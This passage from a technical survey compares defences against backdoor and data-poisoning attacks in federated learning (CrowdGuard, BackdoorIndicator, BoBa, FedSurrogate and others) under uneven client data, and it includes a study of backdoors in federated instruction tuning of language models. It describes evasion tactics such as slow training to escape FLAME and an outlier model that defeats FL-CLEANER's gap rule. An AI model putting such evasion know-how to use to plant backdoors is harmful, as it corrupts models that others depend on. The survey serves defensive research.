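CrowdGuard may cope with label skew because it compares the models under test with one another. An honest model trained without dogs will look unusual to a validator whose data contains only dogs, but so will most of the other models. Only a model that stands out from the median loses the vote. This requires an honest majority among the participating clients, which Rieger and colleagues assume.

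In CrowdGuard's standard test, 9 of 20 clients were malicious. Each client held 2,560 CIFAR-10 images, all from one class before the attackers added their poison. The attackers relabelled photos of cars in front of striped walls, which made up 10% of their data. Without a defence, the backdoor worked 80% of the time. CrowdGuard flagged all nine malicious models and no honest ones, the backdoor stopped working, and accuracy was the same as without an attack.

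Rieger and colleagues report the same perfect detection for Dirichlet splits, two classes per client, and ten clients who each held a different class, at poisoned data rates from 10% to 90%. The one exception was the first round of training a randomly initialised model, when CrowdGuard accepted every model. These are strong results for false labels, but the malicious models had all learned the backdoor perfectly, and no test used a poisoned data rate below 10%. The 2025 comparison of nine detectors has since tested CrowdGuard and FLShield on several types of skew.

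### BackdoorIndicator

BackdoorIndicator doesn't need validators. Li and Dai noticed that a backdoor fades when a model trains only on clean data, but can persist if someone plants a second backdoor with the same target label. The server can therefore plant a harmless backdoor and check which clients' models preserve it.

1. The server collects about 800 images unrelated to the model's task, such as pictures from CIFAR-100 for a CIFAR-10 model. It gives each one a random label from the model's own classes.
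2. It trains the global model briefly on these images, with a penalty for changing the model too much, and sends the result to the clients.
3. When the clients return their models, it checks how many of the planted images still receive their planted labels. It does this separately for each label.
4. If the highest of these rates exceeds a threshold, usually 95%, the server rejects the model. The label concerned is also the suspected target of the backdoor.

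The server must be honest and see every client's model, so the method can't run under ordinary secure aggregation. But it needs no clean task data and no honest majority. In a test on false labels where 60% of the clients in each round were malicious, it caught 94% of malicious updates.

The next table gives results over 250 rounds, with one attacker per round, against the same false-label backdoor that Li and Dai used to test FLAME. Honest clients again trained at a learning rate of 0.05.

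| Dirichlet alpha | Attacker's learning rate | Malicious updates caught | Honest updates flagged | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 98.0% | 19.7% | 11.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.055 | 97.6% | 21.2% | 9.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 99.2% | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 87.2% | 21.2% | 26.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 100% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.055 | 89.6% | 18.6% | 56.2% |

Training slowly did not help the attacker as it had against FLAME, but the attack could succeed even if the defense missed only a few malicious updates. In the last row, BackdoorIndicator missed 26 of 250, and the backdoor still worked more than half the time.

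In the first row, the server flagged more honest updates than malicious ones, an average of 1.77 against 0.98 per round, so only about 36% of the flagged updates were malicious. That test had an attacker in every round. If the attacker were one ordinary client among 100, chosen for a tenth of the rounds, the figure would be about 5%.

*Coward* (2025) attributes misjudgments to neural networks' tendency to assign unfamiliar images to arbitrary classes with high confidence. Label skew could make this worse. If an honest client has only dog images, its model may label almost everything a dog, including the planted images labelled "dog". Its score for that label would then approach 100%, and the server would reject it.

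An attacker who knows the method can first train on clean data to erase the planted task, then add the backdoor. This reduced the true positive rate to 53% in Li and Dai's test. Limiting the size of updates raised it to 75%.

### What validators can learn from the models

Cross-checking creates a privacy risk. In plain federated averaging, only the server sees individual updates. With cross-checking, a malicious client that acts as a validator may receive them too, and can try to reconstruct other people's images from them.

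Zhao and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging updates before sending them out and by adding random noise. Averaging fewer updates at a time makes poison easier to find but reveals more about each client. Kabir and colleagues tried to reconstruct CIFAR-10 training images from FLShield's blended models, but the results were unrecognisable even when the attacker knew the images' labels.

CrowdGuard sends out unblended models but keeps them inside secure enclaves, sealed areas of a processor that even the computer's owner can't read. Before sending a model, the server checks what code the enclave is running. Validating 20 models took about 30 seconds per client. The method is practical for hospitals with suitable machines, but some phones don't let outside developers run code in their enclaves.

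Rieger and colleagues assume that the enclaves are secure. They note that known attacks leak less than 100 bytes per second, which they call negligible compared with the size of a model. At that rate, copying a network with 2.7 million parameters of four bytes each would take 30 hours. But a 32-byte encryption key would leak in less than a second, and it could give an attacker access to models as they travel between machines.

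### One wrong answer among thousands

The CrowdGuard, FLShield and BackdoorIndicator papers report no tests on clean-label poison, but how the methods work gives some indication of what they could detect.

Targeted poisoning is the hardest case for a validator. If an attacker wants the model to classify one particular airplane photo as a frog, a validator cannot observe the error directly unless it has that photo. Adding more validators helps little if the photo is the attacker's own.

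A small loss of overall accuracy would not reveal the attack either. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the global model's accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points from 95%. If a malicious client's own model lost the same amount, a validator with 2,560 images would see about 133 errors instead of 128. The number of errors typically varies by about 11 between random sets of that size. Testing all the models on the same images removes that source of variation, but honest models trained on different data would probably disagree on many more than five images.

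Even a validator that held the target might not notice the poison. Suppose it has 200 airplane photos, and the poison lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer for the target from 90% to 1%. The loss on that photo rises by 4.5, which raises the average loss for airplanes by only 0.0225. FLShield's blending would probably reduce the effect further.

Kabir and colleagues argue that an attack with little enough poison to pass FLShield will not work. When they poisoned four examples in each batch of 64, their backdoor succeeded only 3.3% of the time, even with plain averaging. That backdoor used false labels and had to work on any image with the trigger, whereas a targeted attack has to change only one answer. Yang and colleagues report success with 1% of the data poisoned, although their evidence has gaps.

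A clean-label backdoor gives CrowdGuard more to detect, because the network has to learn to recognise the trigger, and this may alter its activations on ordinary images. If the poison is sparse, however, CrowdGuard's squaring makes its effect even smaller relative to that of skewed data. Suppose poison moves a model's activations 1% further than the validator's own, while skewed data moves an honest client's 30% further. Their scores are 0.0001 and 0.09, so a thirtyfold difference becomes 900-fold.

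BackdoorIndicator assumes that backdoor examples look out of place among clean examples of the target class. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" fits that assumption, but a speed-limit sign with a small yellow square may not, so learning it might do little to preserve the task the server planted. A feature-collision poison could be easier to catch. It has the features of an airplane, so training on it with the label "frog" might help preserve what the model learned from unrelated images that the server also labelled "frog". But if a client had five such poisons among 500 images, training on the other 495 would still be erasing the planted task.

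## The 2025 comparison of nine detectors on uneven data

Each detector's designers chose their own attacks and data splits, so the detectors can't be ranked fairly from their papers. Ye and colleagues tested nine detectors under the same conditions. Six of them are FLAME, FoolsGold, FLTrust, FLDetector, CrowdGuard and FLShield. The other three also judge clients by their updates. FreqFed converts the updates into frequencies and clusters them, Multi-metrics adds up each update's distances from all the others, and FL-Defender compares changes to the output layer. The comparison doesn't include BackdoorIndicator.

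### The setup

The standard test has 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, and the server picks 25 at random in each round. In each malicious client's data, 20% of the examples are poisoned. A round includes 7.5 malicious clients on average. They outnumber the honest ones in fewer than 1% of rounds, so the honest majority that most of these detectors need is almost always present.

The main attack is a backdoor with false labels. The attacker splits a trigger into pieces. Each malicious client adds one piece to some of its images and labels those images as the target class. At test time, the attacker uses the whole trigger.

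Ye and colleagues count a defence as successful if the attack success rate, which they call backdoor accuracy, falls below 20% and ordinary accuracy drops by no more than 3%. They judge FLDetector by its true positive rate instead, because the model learns the backdoor while FLDetector is still collecting the history it needs. In general, a detector needed a true positive rate above 95% to succeed. Even at 95%, about three malicious updates get past the detector every eight rounds.

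The six datasets are CIFAR-10, the similar but harder CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, two sets of handwritten characters (EMNIST and FEMNIST), and LOAN, a table of loan applications. Ye and colleagues divided the first four in several ways:

- **Label skew.** Dirichlet splits at an alpha of 0.1 or 0.5, or exactly two or three classes per client.
- **Feature skew.** An even split with random noise added to the images, from almost none for the first client to a standard deviation of 0.1 for the last.
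- **Quantity skew.** The same mix of classes everywhere, but Dirichlet-distributed amounts of data at an alpha of 0.5.

FEMNIST and LOAN have natural splits, by writer and by US state.

### Results by type of skew

The table shows the pattern on CIFAR-10. Percentages are attack success rates with the detector running.

| Detector | Alpha 0.1 | Two classes per client | Alpha 0.5 or three classes | Feature noise | Quantity skew |
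|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Fails, 91.9% | Works | Works | Works | Works, but less clearly |
| FreqFed | Fails, 93.5% | Works | Works | Works | Weakened |
| FLDetector | Fails, 96.3% | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| FLShield | Fails, over 93% | Fails, over 93% | Works | Works | Works |
| FoolsGold | Fails, over 92% | Fails, over 92% | Fails, over 92% | Works | Works |
| CrowdGuard | Fails, over 90% | Fails, over 90% | Fails, over 90% | Works | Fails, over 90% |
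| FL-Defender | Fails, over 95% | Fails, over 95% | Fails, over 95% | Fails | Fails |
| FLTrust | Fails, over 92% | Fails, over 92% | Fails, over 92% | Fails, over 92% | Fails, over 92% |
| Multi-metrics | Poor, mostly over 90% | Poor, mostly over 90% | Poor, mostly over 90% | Poor, mostly over 90% | Poor, mostly over 90% |

Even the best detectors failed under severe label skew. FLTrust usually caught 45% to 55% of the malicious clients, about what a coin toss would catch. Under feature noise and quantity skew, FL-Defender lowered the attack's success by 14 to 23 percentage points, which was too little to count as a successful defense.

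FLAME failed at an alpha of 0.1, although Nguyen and colleagues, who designed it, found that it stopped the backdoor at every level of skew. They measured only one round, whereas Ye and colleagues continued the attack over successive rounds, and clipping and noise no longer made up for what the filter missed.

CrowdGuard also did far worse than in the tests by its designers, Rieger and colleagues, who reported perfect detection under severe label skew. One possible reason is that clients had less data. Rieger and colleagues' clients held 2,560 images each, whereas 100 clients sharing CIFAR-10 hold about 500 on average. Ye and colleagues observe that honest models trained on few examples generalise poorly and so give more varied outputs, which makes a backdoored model stand out less. The attacks also differed between the two sets of tests.

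Quantity skew can also hide the attacker. A malicious client with few images learns less of the backdoor, which makes its update harder for FLAME and FreqFed to distinguish from an honest client's.

Feature noise had almost no effect compared with an even split, and most detectors also succeeded on FEMNIST, where handwriting differs between clients. Neither test is demanding, since light noise leaves the images easy to recognise and Ye and colleagues suggest that FEMNIST is an easy task. They acknowledge that these two cases can't represent the feature skew of real federations.

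On LOAN, only FoolsGold and FL-Defender succeeded, which both concentrate on the output layer. The states have similar proportions of good and bad loans, so honest clients change that layer in similar ways and the backdoor stands out. FLShield had done well on loan records in its designers' tests, but the attack in those tests swapped labels without using a trigger.

### Where FLAME starts to fail

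Ye and colleagues then increased the label skew in small steps for three of the best detectors. On CIFAR-10, FLAME became ineffective at an alpha of around 0.4, or when each client held only one class. On CINIC-10, FLShield failed even with evenly spread data.

An alpha of 0.4 may sound milder than two classes per client, where FLAME still worked. To compare them, take the shares of one class that the clients hold, square them and add them up. One divided by this sum is the effective number of clients holding the class. If 20 clients have equal shares, it is 20. For a Dirichlet split among 100 clients it is roughly

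$$\frac{100\alpha+1}{\alpha+1}.$$

The next table gives this number for CIFAR-10, along with the expected spread in the total number of images per client.

| Split among 100 clients | Effective number of clients per class | Standard deviation of client size, relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha 0.1 | 10 | 95% |
| Two classes per client | 20 | 0% |
| Alpha 0.4 | 29 | 49% |
| Three classes per client | 30 | 0% |
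| Alpha 0.5 | 34 | 44% |

At an alpha of 0.4, each class is spread over more clients than in the two-class split, so the concentration of classes can't be the only reason for FLAME's failure. Dirichlet splits also give clients different amounts of data, which probably contributes. An operator therefore can't treat 0.4 as a general safety limit. The effect of a given alpha also depends on the number of clients and classes.

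### Harder tasks and larger models

The detectors did slightly worse on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. They failed in almost every case on CINIC-10, which has ten classes but a larger and more varied set of images. Failures also became more common when Ye and colleagues replaced the 18-layer network with 34- and 50-layer versions.

The paper attributes this to the difficulty of the task. Honest clients' models no longer improve in the same direction, so they form a looser group. FLDetector's predictions and FLShield's loss measurements also become less accurate for honest clients. But clients with more images also take more training steps in each round, which alone can drive their models apart. The CINIC-10 comparison does not separate this effect from that of the greater variety of the images.

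In either case, tests on small, easy datasets probably make detectors look better than they would be in practice.

### One class per client

In the most extreme split, each honest client holds a single class. No client can check another's labels, because it has no images of the other's class. Ye and colleagues combined this split with an edge-case backdoor, in which the malicious clients hold images unlike the other clients' data and give them all a false label.

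Of the nine detectors, only FoolsGold succeeded. The malicious clients all drew on the same kind of image, so their updates resembled one another, while most honest updates did not.

Two detectors, FLDetector and FLShield, ranked the malicious clients as less suspicious than the honest ones. The malicious clients' updates were more predictable under FLDetector, and their models had better loss scores under FLShield. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the global model, which had difficulty learning from honest clients with such different data and learned from the consistent malicious group instead.

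The size of the malicious group helps explain why the scores were reversed. If the 70 honest clients are spread evenly over ten classes, each class has seven. The malicious group has 30 clients, more than four times as many as any group of honest clients that share a class. A smaller malicious group might not have reversed the scores.

Ye and colleagues point out that an attacker could escape FoolsGold by changing the training objective or by adding noise as Fung and colleagues described. Zawad and colleagues warned in 2021 that honest clients' overfitting to skewed data could help attackers disguise themselves.

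### Less poison is harder to find

Ye and colleagues tested the false-label backdoor on CIFAR-10 with poisoned data rates from 10% to 50%. With a detector running, the attack's success generally fell as the rate rose, even though a higher rate should help the attacker. With two classes per client, FoolsGold failed at a rate of 20% but stopped the attack at 40% and 50%. More poison moved the malicious updates further from the honest ones, which made the malicious updates easier to remove.

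Longer training by the malicious clients had a similar effect. With two classes per client, FLAME failed when the malicious clients made one pass over their data but succeeded when they made three, six or nine. This fits Li and Dai's result, in which an attacker escaped FLAME by training more slowly than the honest clients. FLTrust, CrowdGuard, Multi-metrics and FL-Defender performed badly whatever the attacker did, which suggests that label skew affected their scores far more than the poison did.

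Perifanis and Pavlidis tested FLTrust against false-label attacks with ten clients whose data was uneven. The malicious clients' trust scores averaged between 0.16 and 0.29, while those of the honest clients averaged between 0.38 and 0.43. The malicious clients' scores stayed above zero because most of their examples were clean (80% in the backdoor attack). FLTrust therefore reduced the poison's influence on the global model but did not eliminate it.

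Poison can also be hard to find when many clients each hold a little of it. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) tested this on language models that learn from instructions and answers rather than class labels. Krum and FreqFed kept the attack's success near zero while fewer than half of the clients held backdoor examples. They failed when more clients did, because slightly poisoned updates were then the norm.

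### Two other benchmarks

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports worse results for two of the stronger detectors under moderate skew. The tests used CIFAR-10 at an alpha of 0.5, with ten of the 100 clients taking part in each round. Ten percent of the clients were malicious, and they poisoned 20 of the 64 images in each training batch and gave them false labels. Against an ordinary fixed trigger, FLAME caught 11.5% of malicious updates, and the backdoor worked 84.2% of the time. Only 4.1% of the updates FLAME flagged were malicious. Flagging updates at random would have been right at least 10% of the time, because detection was measured only in rounds where at least one of the ten clients was malicious.

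In all five attacks that Dao and colleagues tried, FLDetector caught 20% of malicious updates, and 40% of the updates it flagged were malicious. These results are consistent with FLDetector removing the same five clients each time, two of them malicious, because of something in their data rather than the poison.

FLAME had worked at the same alpha in Ye and colleagues' tests, and the trigger may explain part of the difference. Against the split trigger, FLAME's true positive rate in *BackFed* rose to 35.6%, still far below the 95% that Ye and colleagues found necessary. The two studies also differ in the number of attackers and in timing, as Dao and colleagues' attacks began only after the model had converged. Lian and colleagues found that the aggregation defences they tried filtered split and whole triggers about equally well, which suggests that splitting a trigger matters little in general.

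Coding errors may also distort such comparisons. The 2026 version of *BackFed* reports that mistakes in the official code of several attacks had exaggerated their performance.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 defences on two image datasets. Its score for a defence against data poisoning is the share of ordinary accuracy the defence preserves plus the share of attacks it stops, so a perfect score is 2. The best defences scored about 1.8 on even data and about 1.6 at an alpha of 0.5. A score of 1.6 could mean the model keeps all its accuracy while 40% of attacks succeed. These attacks also used false labels.

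FLTrust was among the best in this benchmark, although it failed almost everywhere in Ye and colleagues' study. On skewed handwritten digits, with several local training steps per round, it cut the average success rate of seven attacks from 75.7% to 13.8%. Zhang and colleagues gave the server examples from the same distribution as the clients' data, and every client took part in every round. FLTrust can weaken an attack without identifying the attackers, and Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on the final model, whereas Ye and colleagues used a cut-off on FLTrust's scores to decide which clients to exclude.

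### What carries over to clean-label poison

Ye and colleagues tested only attacks that used false labels, so any conclusion about clean-label poison is an inference from their results. That inference is stronger for some results than for others.

The failures carry over fairly well to clean-label poison. Label skew would hide it too, and correctly labelled examples usually produce smaller gradients than mislabelled ones. There may also be much less poison. Ye and colleagues never tested with less than 10% of the data poisoned, while Yang and colleagues report a successful attack at 1%. If each poisoned example had the same effect, poison at 1% would shift a client's gradient a twentieth as far as in Ye and colleagues' standard test. A detector that missed the poison in that test would be unlikely to catch it at 1%.

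This argument is weaker for attacks that produce large updates despite their correct labels, as CACTUS did and feature collision may do at first.

These successes carry over poorly to clean-label poison. FLAME's good results at an alpha of 0.5 depended on malicious clients training on many mislabelled images. FoolsGold and FL-Defender focus on the output layer because false labels change it most, but clean-label poison may change it much less.

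Targeted poisoning would also need a stricter test of whether a defence succeeds. This study counts a defence as successful even when the backdoor still works on 15% of test images, but an attacker with a single target needs the model to misclassify only that target.

### Pessimism, advice and rival claims

Ye and colleagues conclude that better detectors of this kind can help only marginally, because honest and malicious clients become indistinguishable when data is uneven enough. They add that an update reflects only a few passes of training, so it carries little evidence of a backdoor. They also argue that a single undetected malicious update can contaminate the global model and make later detection harder.

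The experiments support this conclusion for the nine detectors but not for every possible design. The claim about missed updates is also too strong as a general rule, because the study's successful detectors could miss up to 5% of malicious updates and still keep the backdoor below 20%.

Ye and colleagues still recommend FLAME, FreqFed and FLShield when clients' data are only mildly skewed. They attribute the success of FLAME and FreqFed to comparing every pair of updates and clustering them without fixing the number of groups in advance. They prefer FLShield's use of a model's final outputs to CrowdGuard's use of every layer, because early layers detect general features that differ little between clean and backdoored models.

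Ye and colleagues also suggest personalised federated learning, in which each client keeps its own version of the model. Clients can share only some of the parameters, or fine-tune the global model on their own data so that it gradually loses the backdoor. They base this advice on other studies and did not test it themselves. Personalisation doesn't guarantee protection, since CollaPois also succeeded against a personalised method. Even if it protects honest clients, it doesn't identify the malicious ones.

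Several detectors designed for uneven data give reason to doubt the pessimistic view. *BoBa* (2024) estimates the clients' data distributions to help separate skew from backdoors, and *Buffer is All You Need* (2025) reports better results than earlier defences on uneven data. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success below 2.1% on four datasets with uneven data, including against the split-trigger attack that Ye and colleagues used. Its detector wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of honest clients, compared with 31% to 32% for the nearest rival that stopped attacks about as well.

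If these results hold up, better design can help substantially, at least against backdoors with false labels. But the detectors' own designers reported them, just as CrowdGuard's designers reported its perfect scores.

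## BoBa and later detectors that allow for differences in client data

Most of the detectors that failed the 2025 comparison judge each client against all the others, so an honest client with unusual data looks suspicious. BoBa compares each client only with others that hold similar data. Later detectors handle differences in client data in other ways, such as looking at a few layers of the model or giving the server its own reference. All of them need to see each client's update or model separately. Their papers report tests on false labels and manipulated updates, but none on clean-label poison.

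### How BoBa groups clients

The server can estimate which classes a client holds from the output layer of its update. With cross-entropy loss, only one of an example's gradients for the class scores is negative, the one for the class on its label. *BoBa* adds up these gradients for each class $s$ and reverses the sign:

$$I_s=-\sum_t \nabla W_{s,t}=\sum_j\,(y_j^s-p_j^s)\sum_t o_j^t .$$

Here $W_{s,t}$ is the weight that connects feature $t$ to class $s$, and $o_j^t$ is the value of that feature in example $j$, which is never negative in the networks BoBa is meant for. The label $y_j^s$ is 1 if example $j$ belongs to class $s$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_j^s$ is the model's probability for that class. $I_s$ tends to be larger when the client holds more examples of class $s$.

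Suppose a client has 80 cats, 20 dogs and no horses, the untrained model gives every class a probability of one third, and each image's features add up to 1. The scores are 80 − 33.3 = 46.7 for cats, −13.3 for dogs and −33.3 for horses, which is the right order. A trained model can reverse the order of cats and dogs. If it assigns a probability of 95% to the correct class for each cat and 60% for each dog, and gives the rest to "horse", cats score 80 × 0.05 = 4 and dogs score 20 × 0.4 = 8. An early version of the paper still reports that the server identified each client's plentiful classes without error, except at the mildest skew, where it got 89% to 96% of them right.

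The rest of a round works as follows.

1. The server marks the classes of which each client has enough examples. The threshold has to suit the dataset.
2. It forms one group per class from the clients that have enough of it, so a client can belong to several groups.
3. It trims the groups to similar sizes and limits how many groups a client can join. This makes it harder for attackers to fill one group or to enter all of them.
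4. Within each group, it finds the client whose update is closest in direction to each client's own, and counts this as a vote for that neighbour.
5. It rescales the updates to equal length and averages them. A client with $K_i$ votes receives the weight

$$T_i=\frac{e^{K_i}}{\sum_j e^{K_j}} .$$

BoBa reduces the influence of suspicious clients but does not remove them. A server could also run another detector, such as Krum, within BoBa's groups of clients.

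### Six clients in two groups

Suppose clients A, B and C hold mostly cat images, while D, E and F hold mostly dog images. F is malicious and has added a trigger and a false label to some of its dog images. For simplicity, each client belongs to one group, and its update is a direction in a plane, given as an angle. The average of the six angles is 47°.

| Client | Direction | Gap to the average of all six | Gap to the nearest group member | Votes | Weight |
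|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cats) | 0° | 47° | 10° | 1 | 12.2% |
| B (cats) | 10° | 37° | 10° | 2 | 33.3% |
| C (cats) | 22° | 25° | 12° | 0 | 4.5% |
| D (dogs) | 90° | 43° | 10° | 2 | 33.3% |
| E (dogs) | 100° | 53° | 10° | 1 | 12.2% |
| F (dogs, malicious) | 60° | 13° | 30° | 0 | 4.5% |

A detector that compared all six clients would rate F the most ordinary, but F stands out among the dog owners. It gets no votes, and its weight falls from 16.7% under equal shares to 4.5%.

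Honest client C loses just as much because, in a group of three, the two closest clients always vote for each other and the third gets no votes, even if nobody is malicious. Using larger groups and putting each client in several makes this less likely. In one example from BoBa's early version, groups had five to seven members and each client belonged to five groups.

Now suppose F labels all its dogs correctly and poisons only 1% of its data, so that its update points to 91° instead of 60°. D and E both vote for F, which receives 33.3% of the weight, twice its equal share. Grouping removes much of the variation that label skew causes, but honest clients in the same group still differ somewhat. If the poison's effect is smaller than those differences, the attacker can receive more than an equal share of the weight because its update looks typical.

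### BoBa's results

*BoBa* reports tests on handwritten digits, clothing images, CIFAR-10 and tweets. The server chose ten of 50 clients in each round, and on average a quarter of those chosen were malicious. Against six backdoors with false labels, the attack success rate never exceeded 0.9%. The abstract gives a figure of less than 0.1%, but several results in the paper's table are higher. With plain averaging, the same attacks succeeded between 10% and 98% of the time on CIFAR-10. BoBa's accuracy stayed close to that of plain averaging. The paper gives no true or false positive rates, because BoBa assigns weights instead of making a yes-or-no decision.

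The label skew was mild. In the split the paper illustrates, each client had five to seven of the ten classes, so on average about 60% of clients held any given class, and almost every client had peers. The paper also reports low attack success on what it calls fully non-IID data, where each client receives 20 blocks of images, each from a single class. If the experimenters assigned the blocks at random, a client would still have nearly nine of the ten classes on average.

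BoBa may not work at all under severe skew. The published algorithm limits every group to as many members as there are clients with the rarest class. If only one client held some class, the algorithm, taken literally, would reduce every group to one member, making voting impossible.

### Faking or exposing a client's data

An attacker who controls the update can alter its output layer and so change what the server infers about the attacker's data. False labels also distort this inference somewhat, even if the attacker doesn't alter the update, because the server counts a dog labelled "cat" as a cat.

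The BoBa paper tests an attacker who appears to the server to have plenty of data from every class. The attack still succeeded only 0.04% of the time, and the server didn't select the malicious clients more often. The paper attributes this to the limit on how many groups a client can join. It acknowledges that the defence may weaken if malicious clients imitate a variety of distributions, and that many other strategies remain to be explored.

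One such strategy would be to claim a rare class. Suppose only one honest client has many hamster photos, and two attackers pretend to have many too. The attackers are a majority of the hamster group. If they send identical updates, they will vote for each other and the honest client will get no votes. The limit on memberships doesn't prevent this because each attacker needs only one group. In BoBa's tests, attackers who sent identical updates succeeded at most 0.4% of the time, but most classes in those tests had many honest holders.

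Inferring a client's class mix can also expose private information. A hospital's mix shows which diseases it treats, and the mix of emoji on a phone may reveal something about its owner. A server that sees individual updates could already infer this, so BoBa requires no extra data from clients, but it makes the inference a routine step. *BoBa* assumes that the server is trustworthy, which leaves clients unprotected from an operator who is curious about them.

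### FedSurrogate

Abacha and colleagues' detector, FedSurrogate, relies on the observation that a backdoor changes some layers of a network more than others, rather than on an estimate of each client's class mix.

1. For each layer, the server measures how much the clients' updates differ in direction. It keeps the five layers with the greatest disagreement.
2. It clusters the clients on those layers and provisionally trusts the largest cluster, which must contain more than half of them.
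3. It scores how well each client's later layers agree with the average, and combines the scores over many rounds. It then demotes some trusted clients and clears some suspects.
4. For each remaining suspect, it replaces the five layers with those of the most similar trusted client, and gives the result 30% of the normal weight. Cleared suspects get 70%.

The paper contradicts itself about the third step. The text says that honest clients score high, but the algorithm clears suspects that score low. Anyone who wants to reproduce the method should check the published code.

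The main tests used 20 clients at a Dirichlet alpha of 0.5. Four of them were malicious, and each put a trigger and a false label on 30% of its data. On CIFAR-10, FedSurrogate's true positive rate was 99.0% to 99.8% and its false positive rate was 5.2% to 9.1%, depending on the attack. FLAME caught as many attackers but flagged 31.9% of honest clients, or about five of the 16, compared with about one for FedSurrogate. The final model was 87.7% accurate with FedSurrogate and 83.3% with FLAME. Plain averaging reached 90.1% but left the backdoors in place.

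This is the strongest evidence for any detector in this group, because Abacha and colleagues report both error rates on four datasets. However, they made detection easier by having malicious clients make five passes over their data in each round and honest clients only two. As with FLAME, an attacker who trained less might escape detection.

Attackers who knew how the defence worked succeeded at most 2.5% of the time. An attack that poisons only the most important layers did no better, but it raised the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 16.4%. When 45% of clients were malicious, however, the backdoor worked 75% of the time.

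With very little poison, the layers where clients differ most may reflect their different class mixes. FedSurrogate would then focus on that skew and miss the poison.

### Detectors with their own reference

A server with its own reference depends less on comparing clients with one another. In *FL-CLEANER*, Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2025) train a copy of the model on 250 images, record how its layers respond, and train a second network to reconstruct these responses. This network reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the server runs each client's model on the same images and uses the reconstruction error as a suspicion score.

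The server sorts the clients by error and admits them one at a time, starting with the lowest. It stops at the first gap larger than 30% of the range of errors. If the errors are 1, 2, 3 and 6, the range is 5 and the largest permitted gap is 1.5, so the server rejects the client with an error of 6. An attacker could exploit this rule by having a second client send a model with an error of 100. The server would reject the second client, but the largest permitted gap would grow to 29.7, so it would admit the client with an error of 6.

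When 30% of clients sent manipulated updates meant to ruin the model, FL-CLEANER caught every malicious client and flagged no honest ones. Without an attack, it flagged fewer than 1% of clients. These results come from two datasets of small greyscale images, at an alpha of 1 and with two classes per client.

There is less evidence on backdoors. Ben Ghali and colleagues tested two kinds of backdoor that use false labels, but only at an alpha of 1, because the attackers struggled to plant a backdoor in the two-class split. They give no true or false positive rates for these tests. With the defence, attack success was at most 0.3% in all four tests. Without any defence, it was 95% and 100% in two of them, but already below 10% in the other two.

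In *GShield*, Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) build the reference from the clients' own early updates. They assume the first 5 to 15 rounds are free of attacks and record how similar the clients' output layers usually are in those rounds. Later, the server rejects any client whose similarity is too far from that average. In one test on network traffic, 25% of clients swapped labels, and the final model still recognised 77% of the attacked class. With FLAME and three older aggregation rules, it recognised less than 1%. On clothing images the advantage was much smaller, 92% against 89% for the best rival. If a client held clean-label poison from the start, its updates would help set the average that GShield uses to judge later updates.

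CLIP-Fed, introduced in *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), filters clients and then repairs the global model. It first removes clients outside the main cluster. The server then generates its own images and trains the global model to agree with CLIP, an existing model trained on images and their captions. Attack success was about 4% or less against four backdoors with false labels.

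The repair does not require finding the malicious client, so it might also weaken a clean-label backdoor. But it might do little against targeted poisoning, because a model can agree with CLIP on generated images and still misclassify one particular photo. CLIP may also be unreliable on specialised images such as medical scans.

The table compares the conditions of the tests. Only two rows include detection rates.

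| Detector | Data split | Poison | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoBa | Five to seven of ten classes per client | Backdoors, false labels | Not reported | Not reported |
| FedSurrogate | Alpha 0.5 | Backdoors, false labels | 98.8–100% | 1.1–9.1% |
| FL-CLEANER | Alpha 1 or two classes per client | Manipulated updates | 100% | Under 1% |
| FL-CLEANER | Alpha 1 | Backdoors, false labels | Not reported | Not reported |
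| GShield | Alpha 0.5 | Swapped labels | Not reported | Not reported |
| CLIP-Fed | Label skew of varying strength | Backdoors, false labels | Not reported | Not reported |

### What it costs to exclude rare data

A client with rare data may have no similar clients whose updates support its own. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) describes this problem with Krum and Multi-Krum, which tend to reject unfamiliar information whether it comes from an attacker or an honest client. In one test, the server accepted honest clients with photos of Southwest Airlines planes much less often than other clients, and only when several of them took part in the same round.

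Suppose one hospital treats most of the patients with a certain rare disease. If the server keeps rejecting that hospital's updates, the model learns little about the disease, and patients at every other hospital that uses the model are also worse off. This harm would be hard to see in overall accuracy. If 50 of 10,000 test patients have the disease and the model recognises five of them instead of 40, overall accuracy falls by only 0.35 percentage points.

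An average false positive rate can hide the same harm. With 100 honest clients, a 1% rate could mean that each client is rejected in one round out of a hundred, or that one hospital is rejected in every round. Detectors that look for unusual data are more likely to reject the same client repeatedly, so their designers should report how often each client is rejected.

BoBa's designers accept that any filter will remove some honest clients with novel data, and aim to make this less likely. BoBa never reduces a client's weight to zero. If a seventh client with only hamster photos joined the six in the example, it would get no votes and 4.3% of the weight, compared with 14.3% if all clients were weighted equally. The penalty grows when other clients belong to many groups, because a client with five votes has 148 times the weight of a client with none.

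FedSurrogate also keeps part of a rejected client's contribution, but it replaces the layers where clients differ most with a donor's layers. The replaced layers may hold what only the rejected hospital could teach the model, and a donor hospital that has never seen the disease can't supply that information. GShield discards the smaller of two clusters even during the rounds it treats as free of attacks, so it can exclude an honest minority before any attack begins.

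In *FLTracer*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compare each client with its own past so that they don't need to compare it with its peers. They report an average true positive rate above 96.88% and a false positive rate below 2.67% on uneven data. They assume that a client's data changes slowly, if at all, and accept that the method will penalize honest clients whose data changes abruptly. A hospital could therefore lose its influence at the start of an outbreak, when its data is most useful.

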